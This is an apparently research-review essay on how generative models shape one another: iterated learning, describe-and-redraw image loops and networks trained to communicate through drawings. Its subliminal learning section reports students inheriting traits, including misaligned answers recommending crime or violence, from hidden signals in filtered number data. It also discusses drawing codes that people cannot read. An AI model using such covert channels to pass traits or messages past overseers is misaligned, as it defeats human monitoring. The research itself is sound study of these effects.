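Chance explains why variety disappears, but not why some pictures would be more likely to survive than others. Researchers who study how languages evolve have a theory, called iterated learning, that addresses this question. The first learner in a chain sees some data, forms a hypothesis about the language that produced them, and uses it to produce data for the second learner, who does the same for the third.

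Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives h before seeing the data, and the posterior, P(h | d), is the probability afterwards. The prior covers everything that makes one hypothesis easier to learn than another, including earlier experience, so it need not be inborn. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all learners share a prior, and each picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior, the chance that a late learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

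For example, suppose a chain of learners could use either stripes or dots to mean "ship". Their prior gives stripes a probability of 0.8. A learner who uses one sign draws the other by mistake 10 per cent of the time. Each learner sees one picture of a ship drawn by the previous learner.

- **A learner who sees stripes** gives the stripes convention a posterior of (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.97.
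- **A learner who sees dots** gives it (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31.

A learner taught by a dots user therefore switches to stripes with probability 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 0.37. By the same reasoning, a learner taught by a stripes user switches to dots with probability 0.09. If the chain begins with a dots user, the chance that a learner uses stripes is 37 per cent for the first learner, 57 per cent for the second and 77 per cent for the fifth. It levels off at 80 per cent, the prior probability of stripes.

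The outcome is different if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. With the same numbers, each learner would adopt the sign it saw, and in the long run both conventions would be equally common. If the prior for stripes were 0.95, even a learner who saw dots would choose stripes, and dots would disappear at once. Griffiths and Kalish found that, for such learners, the result depends on both the prior and how much data passes between generations. A chain can also preserve an arbitrary convention indefinitely if each learner copies the last one perfectly.

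People behave much as the theory predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment in which chains of people learned how one quantity depended on another. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations. Similar dynamics appear in learners that adjust step by step, as neural networks do. The proof applies only roughly to such networks, which *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes as far from ideal Bayesian learners.

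An image generator's prior comes from its design and its original training data, and generators from different companies share much of both. Two generators might therefore drift towards the same kind of image, such as lighthouses at dusk, even if each trained only on its own pictures. To show that exchanging images made them alike, an experiment would have to compare them with a second pair that never trained on each other's images.

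### Subliminal learning

So far, everything one model has learned from another has been visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. The fuller version of the study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the main experiment:

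1. The researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls. This copy was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and threw away every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

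The student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training. Preferences shifted for all ten animals and trees in the main experiment. Training on numbers from a teacher with no instruction, or from one that preferred a different animal, had no comparable effect.

More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure computer code, which also made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. Almost 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, such as recommendations of crime or violence, compared with below 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers.

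The numbers affected the student only when training used them to change its weights, the adjustable values inside the network. When the researchers put the same numbers into the model's prompt instead, its preferences stayed the same, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. A model asked to guess the teacher's trait from the numbers did no better than chance. Both results suggest that the student isn't decoding a hidden message.

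Students reliably acquired the trait only when they started from the same weights as the teacher. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but an OpenAI developer has said that both started from the same weights.

A theorem helps to explain why. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ_T. The student then takes one step, Δ_S, towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs whatever. Cloud and colleagues prove that

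Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

which means that the student never moves away from the teacher. Unless the two steps are exactly at right angles, the student also gets better at whatever the teacher was learning. The two models' outputs differ only because of the teacher's step, so anything that reduces the difference tends to lead the same way. If the starting weights are different, that difference swamps the teacher's small step, and the student learns roughly what it would have learned from the teacher before the teacher acquired the trait. The proof covers one small step on unfiltered outputs, whereas the experiments took many steps and filtered the data.

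Later experiments have found exceptions to the common-start condition, most of them small. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama student, from a different model family, did so in a few per cent, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also found statistically significant transfer between models with different starting weights and different designs. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that the skill of counting letters could pass to a student with the same base model as its teacher. But a student from another family scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as its control's 9.3 per cent, although it could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

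Researchers disagree about what happens inside the models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher's instruction works like a fixed list of numbers added to its internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list. Part of that list is specific to the model, which would explain why students learn much more from related teachers than from unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by restricting how a model's weights can change. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small image classifier that they trained without it.

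### Subliminal learning with images

That classifier had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained the teacher's ten digit outputs on real digits. They then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student became good at recognizing digits without having seen a digit or a digit label. This worked when the two networks had the same starting weights, and to a lesser extent when the student had first learned to imitate the teacher as it was before training.

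In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers would show up in pictures. They used a Qwen vision-language model that also serves as an image generator's text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into a numerical representation. They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models with a strong preference for a particular thing, then used the students as the generator's text encoder and left the rest of the generator unchanged.

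With a cat student in place, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced pictures of cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Owls became 7.9 points more common for "A creature of the night." Colours and art styles changed by less than one point on average, although the students' representations of images had also shifted towards those traits.

Amjith and colleagues attribute much of this to a constant change that the student adds to every part of a prompt. This small change can alter which animal appears, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on how the encoder represents the word "dress". The change also conveyed a topic more than an attitude, since even students of a teacher that hated cats drew more cats.

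*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that hidden preferences can pass from teacher to student through the teacher's outputs on an unrelated visual task. But none of these experiments used a teacher's pictures to pass a trait to another image generator. Pictures probably could carry traits this way, since numbers, code and written reasoning all can, and a picture has far more room for faint patterns. The effect would probably be weak between generators from different companies.

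Unrelated networks can learn the faint features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which belong to the photographs. Subliminal learning, by contrast, works best between models that share starting weights. It resembles a private code in that other models learn less from the data. But the advantage comes from the shared weights rather than from using signs together, and the models couldn't have settled on a different pairing of numbers and animals.

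The content is also very limited. All 10,000 number sequences push the student towards the same preference for owls. A whole dataset might reveal which of ten things the teacher preferred, which is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A single sequence reveals nothing about what the teacher was looking at.

### Imitation does not reward being understood

Training a generator on another model's pictures rewards it for producing similar pictures, whether or not anyone can tell a ship from a cat in them. Such training can therefore destroy a visual code as easily as spread one.

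Suppose generator A draws stripes for ships and dots for cats, while generator B does the reverse. A suitable receiver could learn either code. If both generators now train on an equal mixture of their pictures, each will draw stripes half the time and dots half the time for both ships and cats. The generators will then be identical, but their pictures will carry 0 bits of information about the subject.

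Random drift might later push each subject towards one sign or the other, as it did with the lighthouses. But nothing would make ships and cats settle on different signs, so half the time both would end up with the same one. With four subjects and four signs, the chance that every subject gets a different sign is 4!/4⁴, or about 9 per cent. Imitation could therefore leave two generators with a shared convention by luck, but this becomes less likely as the number of subjects grows. By contrast, the two-state version of Skyrms's urn game, which rewards players for success, always ends in a working code.

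Experiments on chains of learners support the same conclusion. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes a 2015 study by Kirby and colleagues, in which learners who didn't have to communicate produced degenerate languages, which fail to distinguish many meanings. When the learners also had to communicate, their languages developed parts that could be recombined.

Developers could introduce some of that pressure into the training loop unintentionally. If they kept only the generated pictures that a vision-language model captioned correctly, they would be selecting for pictures that informed the model. The pressure would be weak if the captioning model never changed, because the generator would have to make pictures that the captioning model could already interpret. For the two to develop signs of their own, the captioning model would also have to adapt, and its success would have to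 depend on the generator's pictures.

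## What happens when models repeatedly describe and redraw images

Two models can also influence each other without retraining, if each works directly from what the other has just produced. The simplest arrangement resembles the telephone game:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a prompt.
2. A vision-language model describes the picture.
3. The description becomes the generator's next prompt, and the cycle repeats.

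The models' weights stay fixed, and neither model receives anything from earlier rounds, so only the pictures and descriptions can change. If both models were perfectly accurate, a picture of a ship would always be redrawn as a ship. *GenCeption* (2024) uses the loop as a test because a better describer should let the pictures drift less.

### Twelve recurring motifs

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran the loop with Stable Diffusion XL generating the images and LLaVA describing them. They had a language model write short scenes, then repeatedly replaced the least distinctive ones until they had 100 starting prompts that differed widely in meaning. They told LLaVA to describe each picture in vivid, artistic terms, using no more than 50 words. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven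 temperature settings, which control how randomly LLaVA chooses its words, for a total of 700 runs.

One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. The first picture showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red.

The researchers measured drift by the cosine distance between the embeddings of two descriptions, which is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and about 1 when they are unrelated. The distance from the starting prompt rose quickly and levelled off at 0.85 to 0.87. After about 20 rounds, the distance between consecutive descriptions also steadied, at roughly 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. The descriptions kept changing, but most runs had settled on a theme.

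To count the themes, Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 final descriptions into groups and looked for the point where adding another group barely improved the fit. They settled on twelve, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palaces, city streets at night, villages, sport and food. All twelve appeared across the range of temperatures.

The figure of twelve groups is rough, because the researchers found between 14 and 20 when they analyzed each temperature separately, and a whole collection can't contain fewer themes than one of its parts. Some groups are also broad, such as one that combines landscapes with animals. Hintze and colleagues say the runs converge on nearly identical pictures, which seems too strong for groups like these. The evidence supports the weaker claim that very different prompts lead to a small range of familiar scenes.

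The researchers also continued some runs for 1,000 rounds. The picture reached after 100 rounds usually kept reappearing, but occasionally a run moved from one motif to another. They examined these longer runs only briefly, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether some motifs last longer than others.

To see whether the result depended on the two models, they combined four generators with four describers and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts. Every pair again ended in clusters of similar pictures, though the clusters varied slightly. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator for 0.2 per cent. These figures don't measure which motif a run reached. The models were also fairly closely related, since two of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion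 and three of the describers were LLaVA or variants of it.

### Where the motifs come from

Hintze and colleagues think the motifs reflect the models' training data. Large collections of captioned web pictures may contain disproportionately many stock photographs, tourist pictures and other commercially useful images. When a description leaves out a detail, the generator fills it in with something common in its data, and over many rounds the images move towards the most typical scenes. The researchers compare this to the chains of human learners discussed earlier, which drift towards what the learners already find natural. The explanation is plausible but untested, and researchers could test it directly by training otherwise identical models on different collections and checking whether the motifs change.

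The instructions probably matter too. A model that must describe everything in vivid, artistic terms may make an ordinary room sound dramatic, and the generator then draws it that way. An earlier art project by Kühr, in *Patterns that Connect*, used a similar loop that often ended at "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink", so not every such loop ends in palaces and stormy lighthouses.

Some loops may never settle. In *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024) paired GPT-4o with the image generator DALL-E 3 and ran 40 rounds from each of 60 photographs. The pictures moved away from the originals without converging on anything specific. In one run, a child playing with a frisbee on a beach had disappeared by the fifth round, and by the nineteenth the picture showed robed figures gathered beneath a cosmic mandala. GPT-4o could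 write much longer descriptions than LLaVA, which may have allowed more drift. Hintze and colleagues also tried longer descriptions, but couldn't meaningfully compare embedding distances between short and long texts.

A text-only experiment gives better evidence about the effect of instructions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts along chains of 50 steps, using six language models and three tasks. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and checked how much the final values depended on the starting values. The value towards which texts drift is called an attractor, and it is stronger when the final value depends less on the starting value. Attractors were strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest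 attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. The attractors also differed between models, so chains that use different models don't all end in the same place.

### Why the starting prompt loses influence

The starting prompt can't regain influence once it has lost it, because each picture depends only on the current description and each description only on the current picture, apart from fresh randomness at each step. This makes the loop a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) analyze several kinds of feedback loop this way in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*.

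Let S be the starting prompt and Xₙ the description after n rounds. The information that two successive descriptions together give about the prompt can be split up in two ways:

I(S; Xₙ, Xₙ₊₁) = I(S; Xₙ) + I(S; Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ)

I(S; Xₙ, Xₙ₊₁) = I(S; Xₙ₊₁) + I(S; Xₙ | Xₙ₊₁)

The last term in the first line is what the new description adds to someone who already has the old one. It is zero, because the models made the new description from the old one without looking at the prompt. The last term in the second line can't be negative. Therefore

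I(S; Xₙ₊₁) ≤ I(S; Xₙ)

and information about the starting prompt can only stay equal or fall. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It would not hold in this form for a chat assistant that kept the whole conversation in view, because the assistant could still look up the first prompt in round 100.

How quickly information about the prompt is lost depends on how easily the loop moves between states. Suppose there are only two motifs, a lighthouse and a palace, and half of the prompts begin in each. At the start, the motif gives 1 bit of information about the prompt. In each round, the image has a fixed chance of switching to the other motif.

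| Chance of switching per round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.001 | 0.99 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.01 bits | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A loop with no switching keeps its bit forever. Vats and colleagues observed something similar with CycleGAN, a pair of fixed networks that turn photographs of horses into zebras and back with little or no randomness. Different starting pictures led to different end states. If a chain is ergodic, however, its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started, so eventually no information about the starting point remains. The occasional changes of motif in the 1,000-round runs suggest that Hintze and colleagues' loop might behave like the middle row, with motifs that look permanent after 100 rounds but can change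 later.

Even if the starting prompt determined the motif exactly, twelve motifs could carry at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, of information about the prompt. Identifying one of 100 equally likely prompts takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Someone who saw only the final motif could name the right prompt at most 12 times in 100, and the true figure is probably lower because randomness affects which motif a run reaches. Hintze and colleagues used the same prompts at all seven temperatures, so they could have checked how often a prompt led to the same motif, but they don't report this in their article. The limit applies only to the motif, and two lighthouse pictures might still differ in ways that depend on their starting prompts.

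### What disappears in a single round

Even the first description of a picture can leave out details. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) studied what the image generator puts in place of the missing details. They started with two collections of photographs. RAF-DB contains faces, mostly in close-up, labelled by emotion, and PHASE shows people in everyday scenes, labelled by activity and emotion. LLaVA-NeXT described the person's activity or emotion in at most 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew a new picture from the description.

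In small trials, the loop seemed to settle quickly. Similarity was typically above 0.8 between successive descriptions, and generally above 0.75 between successive pictures from the second round onwards. The researchers therefore ran only one round on the full collections. This was enough to show large immediate shifts, but not whether they would have continued, because small changes from one round to the next can add up.

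| Photographs | Apparent trait of the people shown | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, happiness | Female | 59% | 92% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Aged 40 or over | 25% | 8% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Asian | 16% | 0.7% |
| RAF-DB, happiness | Black | 8% | 20% |
| PHASE, dance and music | Female | 23% | 66% |
| PHASE, dance and music | Younger | 33% | 86% |
| PHASE, sport | Female | 9% | 20% |

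People in the redrawn pictures looked younger for every emotion in both collections, and more of them looked female for every emotion except fear in PHASE, where the change was not statistically significant. Some shifts match stereotypes, such as the association of women with emotion, but others don't, such as the increase in women playing sport. The original photographs came with labels, whereas LLaVA-NeXT labelled the new pictures, so the labelling may explain part of the difference.

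Most of the descriptions used neutral words such as "person" and "they", and few mentioned age or ethnicity, so the generator filled in the missing details with its own defaults. This may also explain why the generator seemed to matter so little when Hintze and colleagues swapped models. They measured change in the descriptions, and if a generator replaces a man with a woman, the description may still be "a person dancing".

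Dogan and colleagues also checked whether LLaVA-NeXT could still identify the original emotion or activity. For happy faces in RAF-DB, its success rate fell from 84 to 53 per cent after one round. For sport in PHASE, it rose from 70 to 82 per cent, perhaps because the redrawn pictures showed more typical sports scenes, which are easier for LLaVA-NeXT to classify. The rise is compatible with the data processing inequality, which means that even an ideal receiver couldn't learn more about the original activity from a redrawn picture than from the photograph.

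### Agents that choose pictures from a shared archive

Neither model in the describe-and-redraw loop chooses what to pass on. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models that choice by recreating Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures together from 2008 until around 2016. A small neural network draws each picture by assigning a colour to every point, and random changes to the network produce variants.

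Ten agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session, an agent saw 100 pictures from the archive and either chose one to develop or started from scratch. It then picked its favourites from 15 variants, and these favourites became the parents of the next 15. After 20 generations, it published one picture. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the agents had no target or reward.

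The agents tended to keep choosing similar images. Under the standard settings, the archives contained dozens of minor variations on a few forms, some resembling foxes and fishbones. When the agents could see their ten previous steps, the archives of several runs filled with almost photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Runs with other memory settings had almost none. Since each run had a separate archive, agents in one run couldn't have copied the cans from another, so the cans must reflect a tendency of the model under those conditions.

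Replacing a quarter of the agents' choices with random ones increased variety, though the pictures became less refined. Giving the agents different personalities also increased variety. With 1,000 personalities, the archive scored 0.734 on a measure of how widely the pictures' meanings were spread, compared with 0.696 without personalities and 0.730 for pictures made by people. But the measure relies on captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and noisy, mostly grey patterns that people can't interpret scored especially high. These patterns made up 10 to 20 per cent of the archives with many personalities and were almost absent elsewhere, so they account for some of the apparent variety.

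The noisy patterns look more like a private code than the lighthouses do, because AI agents repeatedly selected them and people can't read them. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial examples. Each pattern might appeal to one personality, or several agents might have shaped it until it appealed to many. The researchers suggest captioning the same pattern repeatedly to see whether the description changes. Consistent captions wouldn't show that the agents had developed a convention, because they were all the same model and could respond alike without having learned anything from each other. The agents were also choosing pictures they found interesting, and had no reason to make their choices informative.

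### Are the motifs a common language?

People sometimes describe these loops as conversations. Kühr presents the art project as a dialogue between machines. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) use a similar loop to study what they call the hidden language of multimodal systems. They started with 400 pairs of things, ran three five-round games for each pair, and counted how often both things were still present. The results for systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen correlated with one another at 0.48 to 0.51.

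By "hidden language", Zhao and colleagues mean how strongly a system associates one concept with another. A correlation of 0.5 means one system's results account for about a quarter of the variation in another's. Each system played the game alone, so this moderate agreement can't have come from exchanging pictures. It is better evidence that the systems have similar representations and tendencies than that they share a language in the sense used here.

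The same is true of the motifs. Some may well be more likely after certain prompts, such as a library after a prompt about a prime minister reading documents. But a person, or another model trained on similar pictures, could learn that association without taking part in the loop. The models also had the association before the loop began, and nothing in the loop would let two models develop a different one.

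The motifs would become signs if systems chose among them to inform one another, as the players do in Lewis's game. Twelve motifs could then distinguish up to twelve subjects. They might make good signals, since a lighthouse that survives dozens of rounds of description and redrawing is hard to garble. In the loops run so far, however, the describer only describes the lighthouse, and neither model is rewarded if the other works out the original prompt.

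## Networks trained together to communicate through pictures

Several experiments have rewarded networks for communicating through pictures. In most of them, one network can send the other only a picture, and both are rewarded when the other works out what it stands for. Some pairs have developed drawings that the partner reads almost perfectly but people can't read at all.

### A drawing game for two networks

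To turn the referential game into a test of visual communication, researchers replace the sender's symbol with a drawing. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, trained pairs of networks on a game with five steps:

1. The sender receives a photograph, which it turns into an embedding of 64 numbers.
2. It turns the embedding into 80 numbers, which are the start and end coordinates of 20 straight lines.
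3. A renderer draws the lines in black on a white canvas.
4. The receiver gets the drawing and a set of photographs, and computes an embedding for each.
5. It scores each photograph by how well its embedding matches the drawing's, and picks the one with the highest score.

Both players used the same vision network, VGG16, which had already been trained to label photographs. Mihai and Hare froze it and trained only the layers they added on top.

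Training has to work out how the sender should move its lines, and an ordinary drawing program would make this very difficult. If every pixel is either black or white, moving a line by a tiny amount usually changes nothing, so there is no sign of which direction would help. Mihai and Hare's renderer instead shades each point according to its distance d from the line:

R = exp(−d² / σ²)

The canvas runs from −1 to 1 in each direction, and σ² is 0.0005. A point on the line has R = 1, which is fully black. At a distance of 0.05, about two and a half pixels on a 96-pixel-wide canvas, R is 0.007, which is almost white. The brightness of a point is the product of 1 − R over all 20 lines, so it changes smoothly as any line moves.

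The error depends on the receiver's scores. If x_target is the score of the right photograph and x_j the score of a wrong one,

loss = Σ max(0, 1 − x_target + x_j)

where the sum runs over all the wrong photographs. Suppose the target is a ship with a score of 3, and the alternatives are a cat with 2.5 and a plane with 1. The cat adds 1 − 3 + 2.5 = 0.5 to the loss and the plane adds nothing. The receiver would choose correctly, but training continues until the ship leads by at least 1.

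Training reduces the loss by working back from the scores to the shades of the drawing, and from the shades to the coordinates of the lines. If moving the end of one line slightly to the left would raise the ship's score, training adjusts the sender to draw the line that way. The loss does not depend on whether the drawing looks like a ship.

### Drawings that people could not read

Mihai and Hare had six people take the receiver's place. Each person saw 30 drawings from each of several trained senders and had to pick the photograph that matched each drawing out of ten. Some senders had trained only to succeed in the game, while others had also trained to make their drawings resemble the photographs.

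| What training rewarded | Lines | Partner network | People, exact photograph | People, right kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 20 | 100% | 8% | 15% |
| Success and resemblance | 20 | 93% | 38% | 56% |
| Success and resemblance | 50 | 100% | 37% | 48% |

When training rewarded only success, people did no better than guessing, which would find the exact photograph 10 per cent of the time. They chose the right kind of object 15 per cent of the time, and Mihai and Hare suggest that people could identify the kind somewhat better than the exact photograph. But 15 per cent is no sign of understanding, because a random choice would get the kind right about 19 per cent of the time if all kinds were equally common. The photographs came from a collection with ten kinds of object, and several of the ten options could show the same kind.

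Six other people played the same games and were told the right answer after each one. They identified 14 per cent of the drawings from the sender trained only for success. Thirty games may be too few to learn an unfamiliar code, and the researchers didn't test longer practice.

Another experiment shows that a drawing need not look like what it represents. Mihai and Hare trained a pair of networks to communicate about photographs of celebrities, but penalized drawings that did not look like one particular picture of a dog. The networks communicated less successfully under this penalty, but differences among the dog-like drawings still conveyed which face the sender had seen.

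These drawings meet the first condition for a code, since they inform a partner. They also inform people less, but people differ from the receiver in vision as well as training. The sender and receiver processed images with identical copies of VGG16, so the drawings may have relied partly on features that VGG16 responds to and people don't. A third network with the same vision but no part in the training would have been a better test of convention, but Mihai and Hare didn't include one.

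### Rewarding resemblance

The term that made the drawings more legible is called a perceptual loss. VGG16 processes a picture in successive layers, from simple local patterns to larger structures. At each of five layers, Mihai and Hare compared the network's response to the drawing with its response to the photograph:

perceptual loss = Σ w × average of ‖S − P‖²

Here S and P are the network's responses to the drawing and the photograph at one position, rescaled to the same overall strength. The average covers all positions in a layer, and w is that layer's weight in the sum. The loss is small when the network responds similarly to the drawing and the photograph.

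The choice of layer affected how recognizable the drawings were to people far more than it affected how well the networks communicated. When the perceptual loss used only the first or second layer, the drawings were unrecognizable, while the three later layers gave them more and more structure. In a version where the receiver had to match a different photograph of the same kind of object, the networks' success rate stayed between 81 and 83 per cent whichever layer the loss used.

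Vision networks trained on ordinary photographs rely heavily on texture, such as fur or brickwork. Mihai and Hare also tried substituting a VGG16 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a collection that makes texture a poor guide to the label and so favours shape. This hardly affected communication success, but it made the drawings look more like the objects. With celebrity faces, both kinds of network communicated almost perfectly. The texture-based network's drawings seemed to vary mainly with the pose of the head, while the shape-based network's drawings also reflected hairstyles, hats and glasses.

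The task influenced the drawings too. When the receiver had to find the same photograph the sender had seen among 100, the sender's drawings of two planes differed. When the receiver had to find another photograph of the same kind of object, the sender tended to use one symbol for the whole category. Lazaridou and colleagues created the same pressure by showing their players different dogs.

The systems did much worse on kinds of pictures they had not trained on. A pair trained on faces got 16 per cent right on photographs of animals and vehicles, or 30 per cent with the shape-based network. This was better than chance, but the drawings still looked like faces.

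### A receiver that can wait

Qiu and colleagues studied how drawings get simpler with use, which requires some penalty for drawing too much. In their game, the sender adds five curved strokes at a time to a shared canvas. After each step, the receiver either chooses a photograph or waits for more strokes, up to seven steps. Both players earn 1 point for a right answer and lose 1 for a wrong one, but each step of waiting multiplies the points by 0.85. A right answer on the seventh step therefore earns about 0.38 points.

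If the receiver is right with probability p, answering now earns 2p − 1 points on average. Waiting one more step for five more strokes, which raises the probability to q, earns 0.85 × (2q − 1). At p = 0.6, waiting is better if it would raise the probability above about 0.62. Once p is above 0.925, answering now is better even if the next strokes would remove all doubt. The sender therefore earns the most when its first strokes leave the receiver in no doubt about the answer.

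The receiver chooses whether to wait by comparing the current canvas with each photograph and with the previous canvas. It tends to wait when the current canvas looks more like the previous one than like any of the photographs.

Before the game began, the sender had learned to trace the main edges of a photograph. Qiu and colleagues then trained the pairs on 300 photographs of 30 subjects, such as rabbits, cups and guitars. The receiver's photograph of the subject was always different from the sender's. They tested each pair on those photographs, on new photographs of the same subjects, and on ten new subjects. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets.

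| Version of the game | Training photographs | New photographs, same subjects | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 98.1% (1.0) | 70.4% (2.4) | 39.4% (3.8) |
| Receiver must wait for all seven steps | 86.3% (7) | 67.9% (7) | 38.4% (7) |
| Sender can't change how it draws | 99.6% (2.4) | 71.8% (3.8) | 45.4% (4.8) |
| One step only | 22.9% (1) | 14.1% (1) | 9.6% (1) |
| Sender can't change, receiver must wait | 99.5% (7) | 76.8% (7) | 48.0% (7) |

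In the full game, pairs learned to identify the training photographs almost perfectly from the first five strokes. During training, the average number of steps first rose and then fell, and success with three steps improved before success with one. Pairs limited to one step from the beginning failed, although they used at least as many strokes as the successful pairs eventually needed. Drawing in more detail at first apparently gave the networks shared drawings that they could then abbreviate.

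The sender gradually came to draw each subject in a consistent way, emphasizing a distinctive part. It reduced rabbits to long ears and deer to antlers. It drew a tall vertical stroke for a giraffe's neck even when the giraffe in the photograph had lowered its head. It ended up drawing every pig with a single line on the right, which is harder to explain by resemblance.

When the subject was new, the drawings became longer. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the way people draw a fuller picture when they have no established sign. The rules of the game explain much of the increase. A shorthand for rabbits and deer doesn't look enough like any photograph of an elephant, so the receiver waits while the sender adds strokes. Because the sender first learned to trace edges, the drawing becomes more complete. Senders that couldn't change showed a similar increase, from 2.4 steps to 4.8, so a longer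 drawing doesn't require the sender to recognize that the subject is new.

The fuller drawings also didn't work very well. With them, the receiver was right 39 per cent of the time, modestly above the 25 per cent that Qiu and colleagues give as the chance rate. But they also describe the receiver as choosing among three photographs, in which case a forced guess would be right 33 per cent of the time and the advantage would be smaller.

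### Iconicity, symbolicity and semanticity

Success doesn't show what kind of signs the networks are using, so Qiu and colleagues defined three further properties.

Iconicity is how closely a drawing resembles its subject in the embeddings of a general-purpose vision network. The researchers estimated it from success with unfamiliar photographs, on the reasoning that a receiver with no established sign must rely on resemblance. The unchanged edge drawings did best on this measure, at 76.8 and 48.0 per cent, and the full game lost some of that advantage.

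Symbolicity is how easily a newcomer can sort the drawings by subject. The researchers took 300 finished drawings, ten for each subject, retrained the last layer of VGG16 on 70 per cent of them, and tested the network on the rest. It sorted drawings from the full game more accurately than drawings from any other version or the original photographs.

Semanticity is the extent to which related subjects get similar drawings. To measure it, Qiu and colleagues took embeddings of the subjects' names, in which "cow" is closer to "horse" than to "hamburger", and correlated the distances between names with the distances between drawings. The full game scored 0.43, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the other trained versions. Qiu and colleagues write that the full game preserved these relations better than the unchanged edge drawings did, but in their reported results the edge drawings scored higher,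 at 0.55.

The symbolicity test gives the newcomer labelled examples, so it measures how learnable the signs are. Clear, consistent pictures of rabbits and giraffes would also score high because they are easy to sort, but they would be icons rather than symbols in Peirce's sense. Testing for convention would mean measuring how well an outsider does without labelled examples. The drawings of rabbit ears are probably best described as conventional abbreviations of icons.

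### How people's drawings change

People's drawings change in much the same way. In *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, Fay, Garrod and colleagues (2003) had pairs of students play a game like Pictionary with 16 concepts, including easily confused ones such as "theatre", "drama" and "soap opera". The pairs drew the same concepts over six games, swapping roles each time. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* describes a similar game in which a drawing of a theatre with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience had become a line and two circles by the sixth round.

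Partners in Fay and colleagues' experiment identified 81 per cent of the drawings in the first game and 95 per cent in the fifth. Outsiders who saw the drawings in random order identified 70 per cent of the early ones and 68 per cent of the late ones. Late drawings were significantly harder for outsiders than early ones when the partners had stood side by side at a whiteboard, but not when a barrier had separated them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the outsiders, who hadn't followed the games. Hawkins and colleagues later found that people who follow one pair's drawings from the start pick up much of the convention.

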